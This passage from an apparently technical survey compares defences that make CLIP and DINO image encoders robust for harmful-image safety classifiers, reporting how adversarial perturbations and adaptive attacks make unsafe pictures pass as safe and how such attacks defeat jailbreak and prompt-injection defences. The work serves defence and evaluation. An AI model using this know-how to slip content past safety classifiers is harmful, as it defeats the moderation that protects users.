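FARE's objective is closely related to the bound. Suppose no change to a picture within the budget can put the new encoder's embedding more than η from the original encoder's embedding of the clean picture. A head trained on the original encoder then scores the attacked picture within ‖w‖η of its old score for the clean one. A builder could therefore switch to the new encoder and keep the existing head, after checking its accuracy and threshold. The secret tokens described earlier have a similar aim but leave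 the encoder's weights unchanged.

The choice of images used to train FARE may also matter. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) applied FARE to the encoders of models that predict how an environment will change, and found it important to train on images from the task instead of a general dataset like ImageNet. For a safety classifier, that might mean including harmful images in FARE's training set.

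### Tests of robust CLIP and DINO

Ordinary CLIP has almost no resistance to attack. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), CLIP's average accuracy on 14 classification datasets fell from 62.03 to 0.05 percent under attacks with a perturbation budget of just 1/255.

Croce and colleagues trained robust versions of CLIP and DINO on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. They tested these models, with the same budget, on deciding which of two pictures is more similar to a third.

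| Encoder | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% |
| DINO, ordinary | 90.2% | 1.1% |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% |

Robust training improved accuracy even without an attack, which is unusual. Croce and colleagues suggest that it makes an encoder rely more on features that people also notice, such as shape. But on standard classification tasks, robust training lowered CLIP's accuracy on clean pictures, as it usually does.

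The more relevant test, on harmful pictures, used the labelled-pool detector described earlier, with its buffer class. The attacker had the encoder, 16 safe pictures and a perturbation budget of 8/255, twice the one used in training.

| Encoder | Unsafe pictures recognised, no attack | Unsafe pictures recognised, under attack | Unsafe pictures classed as safe, under attack | Safe pictures recognised, no attack |
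|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.0% | 89.4% |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% | 18.6% | 88.6% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 79.0% | 70.4% | 8.2% | 74.2% |
| DINO, ordinary | 86.8% | 12.7% | 77.1% | 79.0% |
| DINO with FARE | 84.4% | 67.1% | 26.9% | 80.2% |

With FARE, CLIP kept most of its ability to recognise unsafe pictures under attack and almost all of it when there was no attack. TeCoA classified fewer attacked pictures as safe, but it misclassified 16.8 percent of ordinary safe pictures as unsafe, compared with 7.2 percent for FARE. The attacker didn't know the labelled pool, and one who did would probably succeed more often against all five detectors.

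Croce and colleagues also combined the robust detector, this time without its buffer class, with the LAION detector, and blocked a picture if either flagged it. Under attack, the combination recognised 91.0 percent of unsafe pictures, compared with 82.8 percent for the robust detector alone and 28.2 percent for the LAION detector alone. It also blocked 10.4 percent of ordinary safe pictures, up from 1.8 percent with the LAION detector alone.

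The 91.0 percent comes from attacking each detector separately and counting a picture as caught if either attack failed. A single picture that fools both detectors is harder to make, so 91.0 percent would be a lower bound on the combination's detection rate if both attacks were as strong as possible. The attack on the LAION detector was weaker than it could have been because the attacker didn't know that detector's head. An attacker who does know it can fool the LAION detector every time, and the combination could then be little better than the robust detector alone.

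In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), two versions of a newer method were 16 and 17 percentage points more accurate than FARE under attacks with a budget of only 1/255, on average over 15 datasets not used in training. FARE had the highest accuracy on clean pictures.

### Defensive fine-tuning by the builder

A builder who has only an ordinary public encoder can try to make it robust while adapting it to the task. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) first tried defences that need less compute on a traffic sign classifier. When they adversarially trained only the head, AdvEncoder and another universal attack, PAP, still succeeded more than half the time on average. The bound helps explain why. Training the head can't reduce how far an attack moves the embedding, so it can only make the head rely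 less on the directions in which the embedding moves most easily.

Their own method, Gen-AF, changes the encoder in two stages. In the first, it adversarially trains the encoder and head together, but changes the encoder much more slowly than the head to preserve what the encoder has learned. A penalty keeps the distances among attacked pictures' embeddings similar to those among clean ones. In the second, it measures how much each layer contributes to robustness and retrains the least important fifth on ordinary pictures to recover accuracy.

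Zhou and colleagues tested Gen-AF on 20 encoders, six tasks and five universal attacks with a budget of 10/255. Under AdvEncoder, average accuracy over the six tasks ranged from 63 to 87 percent across encoders. Some individual results were much worse, and on one task PAP cut a classifier's accuracy from 84.4 to 14.2 percent.

They also compared Gen-AF with three older kinds of adversarial training on one task, using two encoders. The table gives the results for one of the encoders, SimCLR. Ordinary training with SimCLR gave 62.8 percent accuracy without an attack. The four methods ranked the same way on the other encoder.

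| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 22.2% | 19.0–23.0% |
| MART | 42.8% | 42.2–42.7% |
| TRADES | 50.8% | 50.4–51.0% |
| Gen-AF | 68.7% | 62.3–68.7% |

Gen-AF has the highest accuracy in both columns, but the attacks hardly affected the older methods either, so the table mainly shows that Gen-AF preserves ordinary accuracy better. The attacks were probably too weak to compare robustness, because the attacker computed each perturbation on the public encoder, which the classifier no longer used after retraining, and applied it to many pictures. The results don't show how much of the protection came from the robustness of the new weights and how much from the attacker not having them. Computing a separate perturbation for each picture on the retrained weights would be a much harder test.

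### What the builder loses by retraining

Gen-AF produces a different encoder for each task, so a company that uses it can no longer share embeddings between tasks. With FARE, the company can still share them if it trains one robust encoder, freezes it and uses it for every task. Gen-AF can also reduce accuracy on clean pictures. With one encoder, accuracy fell from 83.2 to 60.6 percent on one task but rose from 83.2 to 92.0 percent on another.

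Retraining can also destroy an encoder's existing robustness. Nern and colleagues tested an encoder that had learned its robustness on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures similar to CIFAR-10. Compared with training a linear head on the frozen encoder, retraining all its weights on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures raised accuracy without an attack from 70.9 to 94.2 percent but lowered accuracy under attack from 42.2 to 3.9 percent. For an encoder from ImageNet, whose robustness had mostly failed to carry over to CIFAR-10, the same retraining raised accuracy under attack from 15.8 to 38.4 percent. A builder who adapts a robust encoder therefore has to test it again.

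### Processing the input instead

A builder can also leave the encoder alone and process each picture before encoding it. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) tested this with a frozen DINOv2 encoder. Dithering reduces each colour channel to a few levels and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels, so areas of the picture keep roughly their original colour. Dithering disturbs the fine pattern of an adversarial change, and a blur afterward smooths out the grain it leaves.

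The table shows the accuracy of a linear head at an attack budget of 3/255. SIA randomly resizes, rotates and otherwise alters parts of the picture during the search so that the attack can survive processing. The informed version also accounted for the dithering.

| Processing | No attack | Projected gradient descent | SIA | Informed SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | – |
| JPEG compression | 94.6% | 52.7% | 2.8% | – |
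| Blur | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| Dithering to three levels | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Dithering and blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% | 77.3% |

Dithering with blur lowered ordinary accuracy by about 4 points and preserved most of the remaining accuracy under attack. Blur alone did almost as well against projected gradient descent, so dithering helped mainly against SIA.

Belousov and colleagues conclude that the defence still works against an attacker who knows about it, since the informed attack lowered accuracy by only about 2 more points. That attack was probably too weak to justify this conclusion. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attacker rounded the colours during the search but computed the gradient as if the rounding had changed nothing. As described, the attack didn't account for the blur, even though blurring is a weighted average with an easily computed gradient.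 One version of the attack, which rounded the colours at every step, left even the undefended classifier with 91.6 percent accuracy. An attacker who included the blur and searched for smoother changes might do much better.

Other defences process the embedding too. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, protect a faulty-product detector built on a frozen DINOv2. Their system encodes several slightly shifted copies of each image, cleans the embeddings with a small network, and takes the median score. They report that the defence raises AUC by about 27 percent under attack, lowers it by at most about 3 points without one, and remains effective against adaptive attacks.

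Some defences leave CLIP's weights unchanged and act only when it classifies an image. Their results depend heavily on the data. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compared eight of these defences. On ImageNet, their accuracy under attack ranged from 10.1 to 60.7 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for undefended CLIP. The best defence on ImageNet reached only 53.7 percent on CIFAR-10, where another reached 82.1 percent.

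### Why defences need adaptive tests

Many defences look strong until someone designs an attack specifically for them, called an adaptive attack. The attacker computes changes to an input using gradients through every step the service applies to it, including any processing before the encoder. If a step has no useful gradient, the attacker substitutes an approximation. If a step is random, the attacker averages the gradient over several random draws so that the change works on most of them.

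*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes a system with a trained head on a frozen encoder taken from an image generator. The system added random noise to the encoder's inputs. An earlier study had reported 46.0 percent accuracy under attack, but an attack that averaged over the noise could reduce this to 17.3 percent.

Simple processing is just as vulnerable. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents that read pictures of online shop pages. When the attacker knew the agent compressed each picture with JPEG, accuracy fell from 40.0 to 8.3 percent. When the agent added noise instead, accuracy fell from 39.6 to 12.1 percent. The test used only 60 pages, so the figures are uncertain, but both drops are large. The attack on ImageBind described earlier overcame JPEG compression in the same way.

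A service could remove adversarial changes by redrawing each picture with an image generator. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that such purifiers cut the average success rate of ordinary attacks to 25.7 percent. But an adaptive attack computed on one purifier also worked on others, so an attacker may not need to know which one a service uses.

Defences for language models have also failed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026). *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only if it computes new attacks throughout training, as FARE and TeCoA do. Even then, the robustness covers only the kinds of attack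 used in training.

### Changes outside the budget

A pixel budget leaves out many changes that an uploader can easily make. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel hardly alters its appearance but can change pixel values along a sharp edge by far more than 8/255. Cropping and rotation also exceed the budget, so a small ρ(x) is no guarantee of robustness to them. In tests by Belousov and colleagues, rotating pictures lowered the accuracy of the undefended DINOv2 classifier from 94.9 to 82.6 percent without any adversarial change.

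Robustness sometimes extends a little beyond the training conditions. The robust encoders of Croce and colleagues still helped on harmful pictures when attacks could change each picture twice as much as in training. When the limit applied to the total length of the change instead of to each colour value, CLIP with FARE kept 66.1 percent accuracy on the similarity task. On a second similarity task, which used small image patches, its accuracy under the same kind of attack was only 6.0 percent.

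A perturbation budget designed for images applies even less well to text, because a paraphrase can replace every word of a request and keep its meaning. A builder could train a text encoder to give known paraphrases similar embeddings, but the robustness bound would cover only the paraphrases someone had checked.
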